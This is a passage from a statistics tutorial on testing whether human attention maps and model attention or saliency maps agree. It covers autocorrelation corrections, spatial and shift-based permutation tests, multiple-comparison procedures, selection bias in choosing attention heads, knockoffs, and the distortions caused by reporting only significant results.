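| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 58–59% |
| News articles (AG News) | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 81–93% |
| Whole film reviews (IMDB) | 179 | 0.37 | 99–100% |
| News articles with questions (CNN) | 761 | 0.20 | 99% |
| Hospital discharge summaries (Diabetes) | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 100% |

Attention agreed with the gradients slightly less in whole film reviews than in single sentences, but the fraction of texts with a significant correlation rose from under 60% to nearly 100%. In the CNN articles, τ was half as large as in the sentences, and the correlation was significant in almost every article. Jain and Wallace warned in the caption of their table that the fraction "largely depends on input length". They also attributed the consistent significance on the hospital records to length, because the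 documents were long enough for a weak correlation to be significant.

A rough calculation suggests that length accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two sets of film reviews. When two orders are unrelated, τ has a standard error of √(2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1))), so its critical value is about 0.33 for 19 tokens and 0.10 for 179. In one class of the single sentences, τ had a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.21. If these values were normally distributed, 63% of the sentences would exceed 0.33, close to the 59% the study found. The whole reviews had a mean of 0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.07, so on the same assumption practically all of them would exceed 0.10.

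A very weak correlation can fail to reach significance even in a text of more than a hundred words. In a set of newsgroup posts that averaged 115 tokens, the mean τ was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other, and the correlation was significant in only 31% and 48% of the posts. In documents of thousands of tokens, almost any consistent relation is significant. Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the comparison on clinical notes that averaged roughly 2,600 to 3,900 tokens, where a τ of 0.03 is significant. The mean τ for their recurrent network ranged from 0.24 to 0.49, and the significant fraction was 100% for every task. They described these correlations as weak, though almost always significant.

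Both studies compared two scores from the same model, and both used recurrent networks that are now outdated. The effect of length applies equally when a current model is compared with a human reader, because it comes from the formula for the standard error. It also applies to the share of Java methods for which Li and colleagues report significant results, because the methods differ in length. The fraction of items that are significant means little unless researchers also report how long the items were.

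### Neighbouring units resemble each other

The calculations so far assume that each word or pixel's score is independent of the others, which is often untrue of attention maps. A reader who struggles with a passage slows down on several words in a row, and a model may give a whole phrase more weight than the phrases around it. If both maps have stretches of high and low scores, two stretches can line up by chance, which makes the maps agree on many words at once.

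The lag-one autocorrelation measures this resemblance. It is the correlation between each unit's score and the score of the unit after it. The effect on the test follows from the variance of a correlation between two unrelated maps, which is approximately

(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ h(i, j) m(i, j),

where h(i, j) is the correlation between units i and j within the human map and m(i, j) is the same for the model's map. If the units are independent, only the n terms with i = j remain and the variance is 1/n. Now suppose that the lag-one autocorrelations are a and b, and that the resemblance fades geometrically with distance, as a, a², a³ and so on. Each unit then contributes 1 + 2ab + 2(ab)² + …, which adds up to (1 + ab)/(1 − ab). The variance equals that of a smaller number of independent units, the effective sample size:

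n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab).

M. S. Bartlett published this result in 1935. For a rank correlation, a and b are the autocorrelations of the ranks. In a method of 50 tokens with a = b = 0.6, the product ab is 0.36, and the effective sample size is 50 × 0.64/1.36, or about 24. The critical value should be about 0.40, but a researcher who enters 50 into the formula will use 0.28. By this approximation, about 18% of unrelated pairs of maps will count as significant, instead of the intended 5%. The rate is about 7% with autocorrelations of 0.3 and about 36% with autocorrelations of 0.8.

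Only the product of the two maps' autocorrelations, ab, matters. If the scores in either map are independent from word to word, the ordinary test is valid however strongly the other map is autocorrelated. Two negative autocorrelations are as harmful as two positive ones of the same size. Negative autocorrelation could occur in reading, because people tend to skip short function words and look at the longer words between them, so the human scores alternate between low and high. A model whose scores also alternate might match them by chance.

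In *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019) correlated the brain-scan signal from one region of a resting person with the signals from 114 regions of another person's brain. The two people were scanned separately and had no activity in common, so about 6 of the 114 correlations should have been significant by chance. The ordinary test found 40, while a test that allowed for autocorrelation found 3. The correction hardly changed the result for one region whose signal had almost no autocorrelation, as the formula predicts.

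The simplest correction is to replace n with the effective sample size. *A global survey of diurnal offshore propagation of rainfall* does this in the formula for t, using the expression above. Medrano, Kheddar and Ramdani (2024), in *Assessing time series correlation significance*, do it on the Fisher z scale. This works for testing whether a correlation is zero, but it doesn't give a reliable confidence interval around a strong correlation, because the formula assumes that the two series are unrelated. Afyouni and colleagues show that under autocorrelation the standard error of Fisher z again depends on the size of the correlation, which the transformation was meant to prevent.

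The researcher also has to estimate the autocorrelations a and b from the item itself. In a sentence of 20 words, each estimate has a standard error of about 1/√20, or 0.22. An estimate of 0.3 could easily come from a true value of 0 or 0.6, so the correction is as uncertain as the correlation itself.

### Enlarging a map adds pixels but no information

The problem is much worse for images because researchers can choose the number of pixels. Enlarging the 14 × 14 maps of Christian and colleagues to 256 × 256 only interpolates between the original values. Each patch becomes about 334 pixels, and the critical value falls from 0.14 to 0.008 without any new observations. Enlarging the maps to 1,024 × 1,024 would lower it to 0.002. Researchers who relied on these p-values could make almost any correlation significant by choosing a larger image size.

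Christian and colleagues based their tests of the differences between models on 200 values, one for each photograph, so the resolution of the maps does not affect the sample size.

The same thing can happen with text. Splitting a token's weight among its characters, as Paltenghi and colleagues did, gives a ten-letter variable name ten identical scores. The finer scale helps align the two attention maps, but calculating a p-value as if the characters were independent would make a correlation look more significant just because variable names were long.

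How many independent units does a smooth map contain? Bartlett's formula gives the wrong answer, because resemblance in a smooth map stays almost perfect over short distances and then drops, instead of fading geometrically. Medrano and colleagues derive an estimate for smooth series:

ν = n √( (A + B) / 2π ),

where ν is the effective sample size, and A and B are the variances of the change from one unit to the next, after both series have been rescaled to a variance of 1. As an example, take two rows of 256 random pixels and blur each with a bell-shaped filter that has a standard deviation of 10 pixels. The lag-one autocorrelation is 0.9975, from which Bartlett's formula calculates that the row contains less than one independent unit. The formula for smooth series gives about 10.

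In two dimensions, the same reasoning gives about n/(2πs²) independent units, where s is the standard deviation of the filter in pixels. With s = 10, two maps of 65,536 pixels contain about 104 independent units, and the critical value is 0.19. With s = 20, they contain about 26, and the critical value is 0.39. This calculation leaves out the effect of image edges and applies to maps that are equally smooth. If the model's map were smooth and the human map were a scatter of independent dots, the number of independent units would be much higher, but researchers nearly always smooth the human map too.

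Doubling the width of the blurring filter divides the effective number of units by four. Blurring raised the scores of all four captioning models, but it also makes large correlations between unrelated maps more common.

### Tests for spatial data

Geographers and ecologists faced this problem long before researchers studied model attention. When two pollutants are measured at hundreds of places, the measurements are not independent, because nearby soil samples resemble each other. Clifford, Richardson and Hémon published a corrected test for such data in 1989, and Dutilleul improved it in 1993. *SpatialPack* (Osorio, Vallejos and Cuevas, 2016) describes both versions and provides software.

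The test estimates the variance of the correlation from the maps themselves. It sorts all pairs of locations into classes by distance, and in each class it measures how strongly the scores at the two locations vary together, separately for each map. It then combines the two maps:

σ² = Σₖ nₖ Cₕ(k) Cₘ(k) / (n² sₕ² sₘ²).

Here nₖ is the number of pairs in distance class k, Cₕ(k) and Cₘ(k) are the covariances within the human map and the model's map at that distance, and sₕ² and sₘ² are the variances of the two maps. This is the double sum from the previous discussion, except that it requires no assumption about how resemblance fades with distance. The effective sample size, M = 1 + 1/σ², replaces n in the ordinary test. Dutilleul's version of σ² accounts for the subtraction of each map's mean, and it gives M = n exactly when the units are independent.

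Osorio and colleagues apply the test to arsenic and lead in the soil at 253 places around a disused smelter in Utah. The correlation is 0.59. Dependence between the observations reduces the effective sample size from 253 to about 156, but the correlation is still highly significant. The correction matters mainly when the correlation is weak or the maps are very smooth, and both tend to be true in comparisons of human and model attention in images.

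To use the test with Spearman's ρ, a researcher can first convert each map to ranks, but the result is approximate because the theory assumes normally distributed scores. Shrinking the human map to the model's grid is also better than enlarging the model's map. A 14 × 14 grid has 19,110 pairs of patches, while a 256 × 256 map has more than two billion pairs of pixels. Using the smaller grid discards none of the model's data and prevents anyone from mistaking pixels for observations. The 196 patches still need the correction because neighbouring patches also resemble each other.

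### Shuffling and shifting

Permutation tests seem to avoid the need for these formulas. The researcher randomly rearranges one map many times, recomputes the correlation each time, and counts how many of these correlations are at least as high as the original. If B of N are, the p-value is (B + 1)/(N + 1). The method doesn't assume a normal distribution, works with any measure of agreement, and handles ties automatically.

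However, shuffling single words or pixels repeats the mistake of the ordinary test. It scatters each stretch of high scores across the whole item, so the shuffled maps have no autocorrelation, unlike the model's map. Their chance correlations with the human map are therefore too small, which makes the real correlation look more significant than it is. Running a million shuffles instead of a thousand doesn't fix this. For Spearman's ρ, the critical values in the table at the start of this section approximate those that shuffling would give.

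Both simulations and real data show that shuffling spatially autocorrelated data can overstate significance. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011), a critique of a permutation test popular in ecology, simulated spatially correlated variables at 200 sites. The permutations produced a much narrower spread of correlations than the true one. *A General Method for Resampling Autocorrelated Spatial Data* (2024) examined five variables, including literacy and commerce, from a famous set of nineteenth-century social statistics about France. With plain shuffling, 6 of the 10 correlations were significant at 0.05. With rearrangements that kept the same degree of spatial autocorrelation, 2 were significant at 0.05 and none at 0.01.

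A valid permutation has to keep neighbouring scores together, and the easiest way to do this is to shift the whole map. With text, the model's scores all move along by the same number of words, and those that pass the end return at the beginning. With an image, the map moves sideways and up or down. The shifted map is as smooth as the original and has the same peaks, but the peaks no longer line up with the places where the person looked.

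Yuan and Shou (2024) point out two weaknesses of this method in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*. Wrapping the scores around makes the first and last units neighbours, which creates a break that the real map doesn't have. The shifted copies are also not independent, because a shift of seven words gives nearly the same map as a shift of eight. The usual p-value is therefore not strictly valid.

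Their own test avoids the wrapping by cutting r units from each end of one series. The remaining piece can then slide up to r places in either direction along the other series, which gives 2r + 1 positions including the original. The test statistic is B/(r + 1), where B is the number of positions, including the original, at which the correlation is at least as high as in the original. The researcher uses this statistic like a p-value. Dividing by r + 1 instead of 2r + 1 makes up for the dependence among the copies. Yuan and Shou prove that the rate of false positives then stays at or below the chosen threshold if one of the two series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour is the same throughout.

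The test needs long items. To reach p = 0.05, the maximum shift r must be at least 19, so the test removes 38 units. A text of 50 tokens would keep only 12, and a sentence of 20 words is too short to test. Simple rotation does little better on that sentence. It gives only 19 other alignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, and reaching it requires the real alignment to have a higher correlation than all the others.

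Images allow more shifts, 195 on a 14 × 14 grid, but they are rarely stationary. People tend to look near the middle of a photograph whatever it shows, and many models' maps are also strongest there. Shifting a model's map moves its central peak towards an edge, where people seldom look. The shifted maps then match the human map worse than the model's map of an unrelated photograph would, so the real correlation looks significant merely because both maps favour the centre. The same model's map of another photograph is a fairer comparison because it has the same central peak.

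## How many tests does a study run, and how should they be corrected?

With two human measures, six models and 68 Java methods, Li and colleagues computed 2 × 6 × 68 = 816 correlations between people and models. They applied the threshold of 0.05 to each separately. If no model's attention were related to the programmers' and every test were valid, about 41 of the 816 (5%) would still be significant. They also correlated the two human measures with each other and the six models with one another, for a total of 1,904 correlations.

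Testing m true null hypotheses at a threshold of α produces m × α false positives on average, whether or not the tests are independent. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the example of 60 tests, which should produce about 3. If the m tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ. At α = 0.05, this is 51% for 14 tests and 97% for 68.

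For each pairing of a human measure with a model, at most 15 of the 68 Java methods (22%) had a significant correlation. If the tests were valid, chance should produce three or four, and if they were also independent, it would produce 15 or more about one time in a million. But neighbouring tokens often have similar scores, which makes the ordinary test too lenient. With the autocorrelations of 0.6 used as an example earlier, about 12 of 68 unrelated pairs of maps would count as significant, so 15 would be unremarkable. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't fix this, because it only works if each p-value is valid.

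### Four corrections

Corrections differ in which error rate they limit. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in the whole set of tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) and Benjamini-Yekutieli (BY) corrections limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with α/m, where m is the number of tests. This keeps the probability of at least one false positive at or below α. That probability can't exceed the sum of the false-positive probabilities for each test, and m probabilities of α/m add up to α.

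Holm's procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. All the results before that one are significant. The thresholds can rise because, if the rejections so far were correct, fewer true null hypotheses can remain. Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer significant results, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni except that it is easier to explain.

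The BH procedure also sorts the p-values, but compares the i-th smallest with iα/m. It finds the largest i for which the p-value is at or below this threshold, then calls that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. A cutoff of t lets through at most about m × t false positives, so if i results fall below it, the false share is at most about mt/i. Setting t to iα/m therefore keeps that share to about α or less.

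The BY procedure does the same after dividing α by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. This sum is 2.72 for 8 tests and 7.28 for 816.

Suppose a researcher tests eight sentences for a positive correlation between a reader's attention and a model's. The table shows the eight p-values and each correction's thresholds at α = 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | BH | BY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0023 |
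| 2 | 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 | 0.0046 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 | 0.0069 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 | 0.0092 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 | 0.0115 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 | 0.0138 |
| 7 | 0.200 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 | 0.0161 |
| 8 | 0.600 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0184 |
| Significant results | 6 without correction | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

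Under BH, the third sentence's p-value (0.020) is above its own threshold (0.0188), but the result still counts as significant because the fifth sentence's p-value is below its threshold. A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over many hypothetical studies, so more than 5% of the significant results in this study could be false.

### What correction costs

The table shows how quickly the Bonferroni correction raises the critical value of ρ for a method of 50 tokens. The last column shows how often the test would detect a true ρ of 0.4.

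| Tests in the set | Threshold for each p-value | Critical value of ρ at 50 tokens | Power when the true ρ is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 80% |
| 68 (one measure and one model) | 0.0007 | 0.46 | 29% |
| 816 (all of them) | 0.00006 | 0.54 | 12% |

With 816 tests, each method would need about 142 tokens instead of 50 to regain 80% power. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, acknowledge that Bonferroni's strict threshold often leaves little chance of detecting a true effect. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* notes that researchers widely use the false discovery rate in exploratory work because it is less strict.

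Even Bonferroni correction doesn't control false positives if autocorrelation between neighbouring tokens makes the p-values too small. With autocorrelations of 0.6, the 816 corrected tests should produce about six false positives, whereas Bonferroni is supposed to keep the expected number at or below 0.05.

### When the tests overlap

The 816 tests share a lot of data. Fixation counts and durations correlated significantly on every Java method, with an average ρ of 0.88, and any two models' maps correlated significantly on 85% of the methods. If one model happens to match the programmers on a method, the others probably will too.

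The Bonferroni and Holm corrections are valid even when the tests depend on each other. They are stricter than necessary here, because 816 overlapping tests give fewer chances for a false positive than 816 independent ones.

BH is valid for independent tests and for some forms of positive dependence. Researchers believed for about twenty years that it was also valid for correlated two-sided tests of normally distributed data. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) refutes this with a counterexample in which a hidden factor shifts the true nulls in one direction and the real effects in the other. At a nominal rate of 1%, the false discovery rate exceeds 1.04%. GPT-5.6 Pro found the counterexample after about 90 minutes, and Dobriban then checked it.

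That excess is tiny, but Lei (2026) constructed worse cases in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* At a nominal 5%, the false discovery rate can reach at least 6.3% for two-sided tests and 8.1% for one-sided tests. These are lower bounds on the worst case, so another pattern of dependence might raise the rate further.

BH's general guarantee is much weaker. With no assumption about dependence, the proven limit on its false discovery rate is the nominal rate multiplied by the same sum that BY divides by, which gives 36% for 816 tests at 5%. Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, proved a limit that doesn't grow with the number of tests, provided that the correlation between tests weakens as they get further apart in the list. Tests of attention maps roughly meet this condition if they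 are listed item by item, because overlapping tests are then next to each other. But in Shang and Guo's examples, with all null hypotheses true and a nominal rate of 5%, their limit is about 15 times the nominal rate, which improves on the older limit only for millions of tests.

BY avoids the problem by using stricter thresholds, but in the eight-sentence example it found only one result where BH found five. *Dependence-Aware False Discovery Rate Control in Two-Sided Gaussian Mean Testing* (Ghosh and Sarkar, 2025) instead uses the correlations between the tests to adjust the p-values before applying a version of BH, and reports reliable control and better power in simulations. Plain BH seems reasonable for most comparisons of attention maps, because the excess that Lei found is small compared with the errors from treating neighbouring tokens as independent.

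### Matching the correction to the claim

A researcher who claims that a model agrees with programmers on one particular Java method needs to correct for all the methods that could have been reported instead. Holm is suitable if a single false claim would matter, and BH if a small share of false claims is acceptable.

Often the claim is only about how many items show agreement. Dror and colleagues studied the corresponding problem in language processing, where researchers compare two algorithms on many datasets and count the datasets with a significant difference. In one simulation, they generated 100 tests, some of them correlated, with no real effects. Counting the significant results overstated the true number, zero, in 94% of the runs.

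They recommend a partial-conjunction test instead. Its null hypothesis is that fewer than u of the N items have a real effect. With p(u) for the u-th smallest p-value, the Bonferroni version has the p-value

(N − u + 1) × p(u).

The researcher starts at u = 1 and raises u until the result exceeds 0.05. For the eight sentences, the results are 8 × 0.002 = 0.016, 7 × 0.007 = 0.049, and 6 × 0.020 = 0.12. Only the third exceeds 0.05, so at least two sentences show agreement. This version always gives the same number of sentences as Holm.

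If the tests are independent, Fisher's method can support a larger number of sentences with agreement. To test whether at least u of the N sentences show agreement, it drops the u − 1 smallest p-values, adds up the logarithms of the others and multiplies the sum by −2. If the remaining p-values were pure noise, the result would follow a chi-squared distribution with 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom. The p-value is 0.026 for u = 5 and 0.11 for u = 6, so at least five of the eight sentences show agreement, though the method doesn't identify which five. It also fails when the tests overlap. In the simulation with correlated tests, it overstated the true number in 23% of the runs, compared with 5% for the Bonferroni version. Fisher's method may therefore suit one model tested on separate sentences, but not six similar models tested on the same sentence.

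All of these methods need p-values for the right direction. A two-sided test of ρ also rejects when the model's order is the reverse of the person's, so not every rejection is an agreement. Dror and colleagues seem to have made the mistake of ignoring direction. They compared two programs for labelling parts of speech in 23 languages, and used Holm's method to identify six languages in which the program MIMICK was better. In their table, the other program has the higher accuracy in three of the six: Tamil, Basque and Indonesian.

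Most papers make the broader claim that the model agrees with people on average. That claim needs a single test across the items (a later section explains how to do it), so the number of tests doesn't grow with the number of items. The 816 tests would become 12, one for each combination of human measure and model.

Christian and colleagues took this approach. Their four trained models gave nearly 39,000 correlations with individual viewers, but they compared the architectures using eight tests, four for each task. For each test, they averaged over viewers and took the difference between two models' scores on each of the 200 photographs. They flipped the signs of these differences at random 10,000 times to see how large an average difference chance would produce. After a Holm correction over the four tests in each task, every p-value was below 0.001. Even the smallest difference, 0.29 standard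 deviations, was about four standard errors from zero, so correcting for a much larger set of tests would not have changed the result.

### The case against routine correction

Some statisticians object to routine correction. A ρ of 0.45 in a 50-token method has a p-value of 0.001, and it is hard to see why that evidence should weaken because the researcher also tested other methods. The choice of which tests to count is also arbitrary. A study could correct for the 68 tests for one model, the 816 between people and models, or all 1,904, and nobody proposes correcting for every test in a researcher's career. Correction also reduces false positives at the expense of missing more real effects, which may be the more serious error in early research.

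The strength of the evidence depends on how the researcher came to report that method. If the 816 tests were independent and all the maps unrelated, the largest correlation, positive or negative, would still average about 0.46 in size. A ρ of 0.45 is strong evidence if the researcher chose the method beforehand, but no evidence if it is the best of 816. The correction should therefore cover every result the researcher could have highlighted. A study that reports every correlation with a confidence interval and highlights none has much less need for correction.

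Which tests are corrected together can decide whether a result is significant. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) used Kendall's τ to test whether 14 measures of explanation quality rank 12 explanation methods alike. It divided the measures into four groups and applied the Holm correction within each group. One group had only two measures, so its single test needed no correction, and a τ of 0.53 was significant with a p-value of roughly 0.02. In the group with six measures and 15 tests, the smallest p-value had to be below 0.0033, so the same τ would not have been significant.

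Researchers can also define the set of tests to correct too late, after seeing the results. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which examines networks that make predictions from tables of data, applied BH to its 30 headline results, and all 30 remained significant. This was inevitable because every p-value was below 0.001, and the list excluded two marginal results for not being significant. The paper calls this check "a weak sieve" and relies more on its corrections within each experiment. A better example is *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), which studies attention in models of gene activity. It counts 153 tests across 37 analyses, separates the 95 confirmatory tests from the 58 descriptive ones, reports that 63 of the 95 were significant after BH, and lists its main null findings.

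The objection about missed effects is strongest when a study reports no agreement, as Li and colleagues did. Correction protects against false claims of agreement, but not against false claims that there is none. A stricter threshold would leave fewer significant correlations and make the absence of agreement look more convincing, even though Bonferroni with 816 tests and 50 tokens would miss a true ρ of 0.4 in 88% of cases.

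### Choosing the best head

Many of the tests a study runs never appear in the paper. A transformer has dozens or hundreds of attention heads, and a researcher who reports only the one that best matches human attention has in effect tested them all. The same is true of choosing the best layer, attribution method or way to combine attention weights.

The size of the resulting bias depends on the number of candidates and the number of items. Suppose that no head has any relation to human attention, the heads are independent, and every sentence has 20 words. A researcher averages each head's ρ over the sentences and reports the highest average. The table shows the expected value of that maximum.

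| Sentences | Best of 32 heads | Best of 784 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of sentences, but only if the researcher chooses one head for all of them. Choosing the best of 32 heads separately for each sentence gives an average correlation of about 0.47 however many sentences there are.

Cross-validation removes this bias by choosing the head on some items and scoring it on others. Christian and colleagues divided their 200 photographs into five groups of 40. They chose the head that matched people best on four groups, scored it on the fifth, repeated this until they had scored on each group once, and averaged the five scores. In both models with transformer decoders, the same one of the 32 heads matched people best all five times on each task.

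They also measured how large the bias would have been without cross-validation. They drew 2,000 random samples of the photographs with replacement, found the best head's score in each, and compared the average with the cross-validated score. The difference was never more than 0.003, even for the two large pretrained models they added for comparison, Molmo (784 heads) and Qwen3.5 (128 heads). On one task, the same Molmo head scored highest in only three of the five rounds, but the model's two best heads differed by less than 0.001, so the choice between them hardly affected the score.

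The bias was small because the study averaged over 22 or 27 viewers and 200 photographs, and because the leading heads were either clearly ahead or practically tied. It could be larger in a study with ten sentences and one reader, particularly if many heads had similar true scores and noise determined which ranked first. Uncorrected selection would also have favoured the transformer decoders, which offered 32 maps to choose from while the LSTM decoders offered one, but the LSTM decoders still scored higher.

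Cross-validation over photographs shows that the chosen head also matches the viewers' attention on other photographs. It doesn't show that the head would match other people equally well, because the same viewers looked at every group of photographs. Testing that would require setting aside some viewers as well.

If a study has too few items to split into one set for choosing the best head and another for testing it, the researcher can multiply the best head's p-value by the number of heads (the Bonferroni correction). A permutation test is usually less strict when the heads resemble one another. For this test, the researcher must repeat the whole search for the best head on every shifted copy of the data, then compare the best real correlation with the best correlation in each copy.

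### Knockoffs

Researchers sometimes want to find all the relevant components of a model, not just the best one. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this for sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that translate a model's internal activity into thousands of features, with only a few active at a time. With 32,768 features, hundreds will correlate with almost anything by chance.

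Enkhbayar's solution uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. They have the same pattern of correlations as the originals, but he generates them without using the labels that the features are supposed to predict. He took the 512 most active features of the small language model Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews and made a knockoff of each. He then fitted one statistical model to predict whether a sentence was positive or negative from all 1,024 features and knockoffs. Each feature's score W is the size of its own coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's.

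An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones have W above t. The procedure chooses the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

where q is the target false discovery rate. At q = 0.1, 129 of the 512 features passed. At most 11 can have had equally large negative scores, or the ratio would have exceeded 0.1.

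Knockoffs allow for correlations between the features, which is where BH's guarantee is weakest, but they require an accurate model of how the features vary together. Enkhbayar assumed a normal distribution, but some of his features are zero in about 95% of cases, which is far from normal. The 10% guarantee is therefore approximate at best.

He concludes that a quarter of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the rest doesn't follow, because a feature can miss the threshold for lack of data or because another feature carries the same information. He also writes that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 selected features are false, but the 10% limit applies to the average over repeated studies, and the share in this one could be higher. The knockoffs are also random, and he used only one seed, so another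 run could select a somewhat different list.

The same method could select attention heads that help predict where people look, by treating each head as a feature. If several heads duplicate one another, the procedure could miss all of them, because each adds little once the others are in the model.

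## What goes wrong when only the significant items are reported?

For each combination of a human measure and a model, Li and colleagues tested whether the model's attention correlated with the programmers' on each of 68 Java methods. They excluded methods with p-values above 0.05 from both the count of correlated methods and the reported mean and standard deviation of ρ.

| Model | Mean ρ with fixation duration (standard deviation) | Mean ρ with fixation count (standard deviation) |
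|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −0.11 (0.41) | 0.01 (0.45) |
| GPT-3.5 with two example summaries | −0.13 (0.42) | −0.24 (0.33) |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.09 (0.52) | −0.10 (0.48) |
| StarCoder | −0.18 (0.48) | −0.31 (0.29) |
| Code Llama | −0.18 (0.42) | −0.13 (0.43) |
| NeuralCodeSum | −0.24 (0.40) | −0.33 (0.33) |

No combination had more than 15 significant methods out of 68 (22%), so every mean in the table leaves out at least 53. This practice, called a significance filter, removes the correlations closest to zero, so the average of the rest can be very different from the average over all the methods.

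### A gap that the filter creates

Li and colleagues noticed that the significant correlations were "often either around 0.5 or -0.5, but rarely in between". They took this as a sign that the relationship between human and model attention varies a lot from one Java method to another.

The filter would produce the same pattern even if the relationship didn't vary at all. In a method of 30 tokens, a correlation has to reach 0.36 in size to be significant, so a list of significant correlations can't contain anything between −0.36 and 0.36. Suppose that a model's attention is unrelated to the programmers' in every method, and that the tokens are independent. The 68 correlations would then center on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Filtering removes the ones near zero and leaves two groups, one positive and one negative. The remaining correlations have an average size of 0.42, and half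 are between 0.36 and 0.41 in size. Their mean is still about zero, but their standard deviation is now 0.43, similar to the standard deviations in the table.

Whether this explains the gap depends on how long the methods are. The paper doesn't report their length, only that the analysis left out brackets, semicolons and similar symbols. The published figures give two clues to it. The first is the typical size of the significant correlations. The mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation, so for GPT-4 and fixation duration the typical size is √(0.11² + 0.41²), or 0.42. Across the twelve combinations it ranges from 0.41 to 0.53. Chance alone would produce significant correlations of that size in methods of roughly 20 to 30 tokens.

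The comparisons between models are a second clue. They were significant for 85% of the methods, with filtered means between 0.55 and 0.76. If the true ρ between two models were 0.6 in every method, the test would detect it 85% of the time in methods of about 22 tokens.

Both estimates are rough, because the methods surely differ in length and the true correlations probably differ too. If they are about right, the cut-off for significance was around 0.4, and the correlations near 0.5 and −0.5 are simply those large enough to exceed it in either direction. If the methods were closer to 100 tokens long, the cut-off would be 0.2. An absence of correlations between 0.2 and 0.4 would then be a real finding, and Li and colleagues' interpretation would be much stronger.

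### Errors of size and of sign

When a real correlation exists, reporting only the significant items exaggerates it. The table shows this effect when the true ρ is the same in every item. Each item has 50 independent units, so the cut-off for significance is a correlation of 0.28.

| True ρ | Significant items | Average size of the significant correlations | Exaggeration | Significant correlations with the wrong sign |
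|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6% | 0.33 | 6.6 times | 17% |
| 0.10 | 11% | 0.34 | 3.4 times | 4% |
| 0.15 | 18% | 0.35 | 2.3 times | 1% |
| 0.20 | 29% | 0.36 | 1.8 times | 0.2% |
| 0.30 | 56% | 0.39 | 1.3 times | below 0.1% |
| 0.40 | 80% | 0.44 | 1.1 times | below 0.1% |

The true ρ increases eightfold from the first row to the last, but the average over significant items increases by only a third. If a paper reports an average of 0.35 over its significant items, the true correlation could be 0.2 or 0.05. The share of items that are significant is more informative, because it rises from 6% to 80%.

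Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, defined measures for both kinds of error. The exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error, is the expected size of a significant estimate divided by the true value. The Type S (sign) error rate is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. They found that exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below 50%, and sign errors when it falls below 10%.

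In one example, a study of nearly 3,000 people found that 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The difference was significant, but earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any real difference would be well under one percentage point. If it were 0.3 points, significant results from studies of this size would overstate its size by a factor of about 25 on average, and roughly 40% would have the wrong sign.

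These calculations need a plausible true value from outside the study, because the study's own significant estimate is the number in doubt. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* objects that they don't help researchers design studies or interpret results. The true value is usually unknown, and a sceptic can always assume a smaller one and get a larger exaggeration ratio. In *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, Lakens (2025) was surprised to find that Gelman himself sees their value as mainly rhetorical and wouldn't use them in practice.

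The objection doesn't justify a filtered average. Even if a researcher could measure every ρ without error, leaving out the items with small correlations would change the average. Researchers can report the cut-off without guessing at a true value.

An earlier review of situation awareness, a person's sense of what is going on around them, used a filter much like Li and colleagues'. To assess whether situation awareness goes with better performance, the review averaged only the significant and nearly significant positive correlations. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, collected all 241 correlations from 38 of the reviewed papers. Only 117 were significant in a one-sided test. The mean of all the correlations was 0.29, compared with the review's filtered mean of 0.46. They put the overestimate at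 56%, and 92% of the correlations were below the filtered mean.

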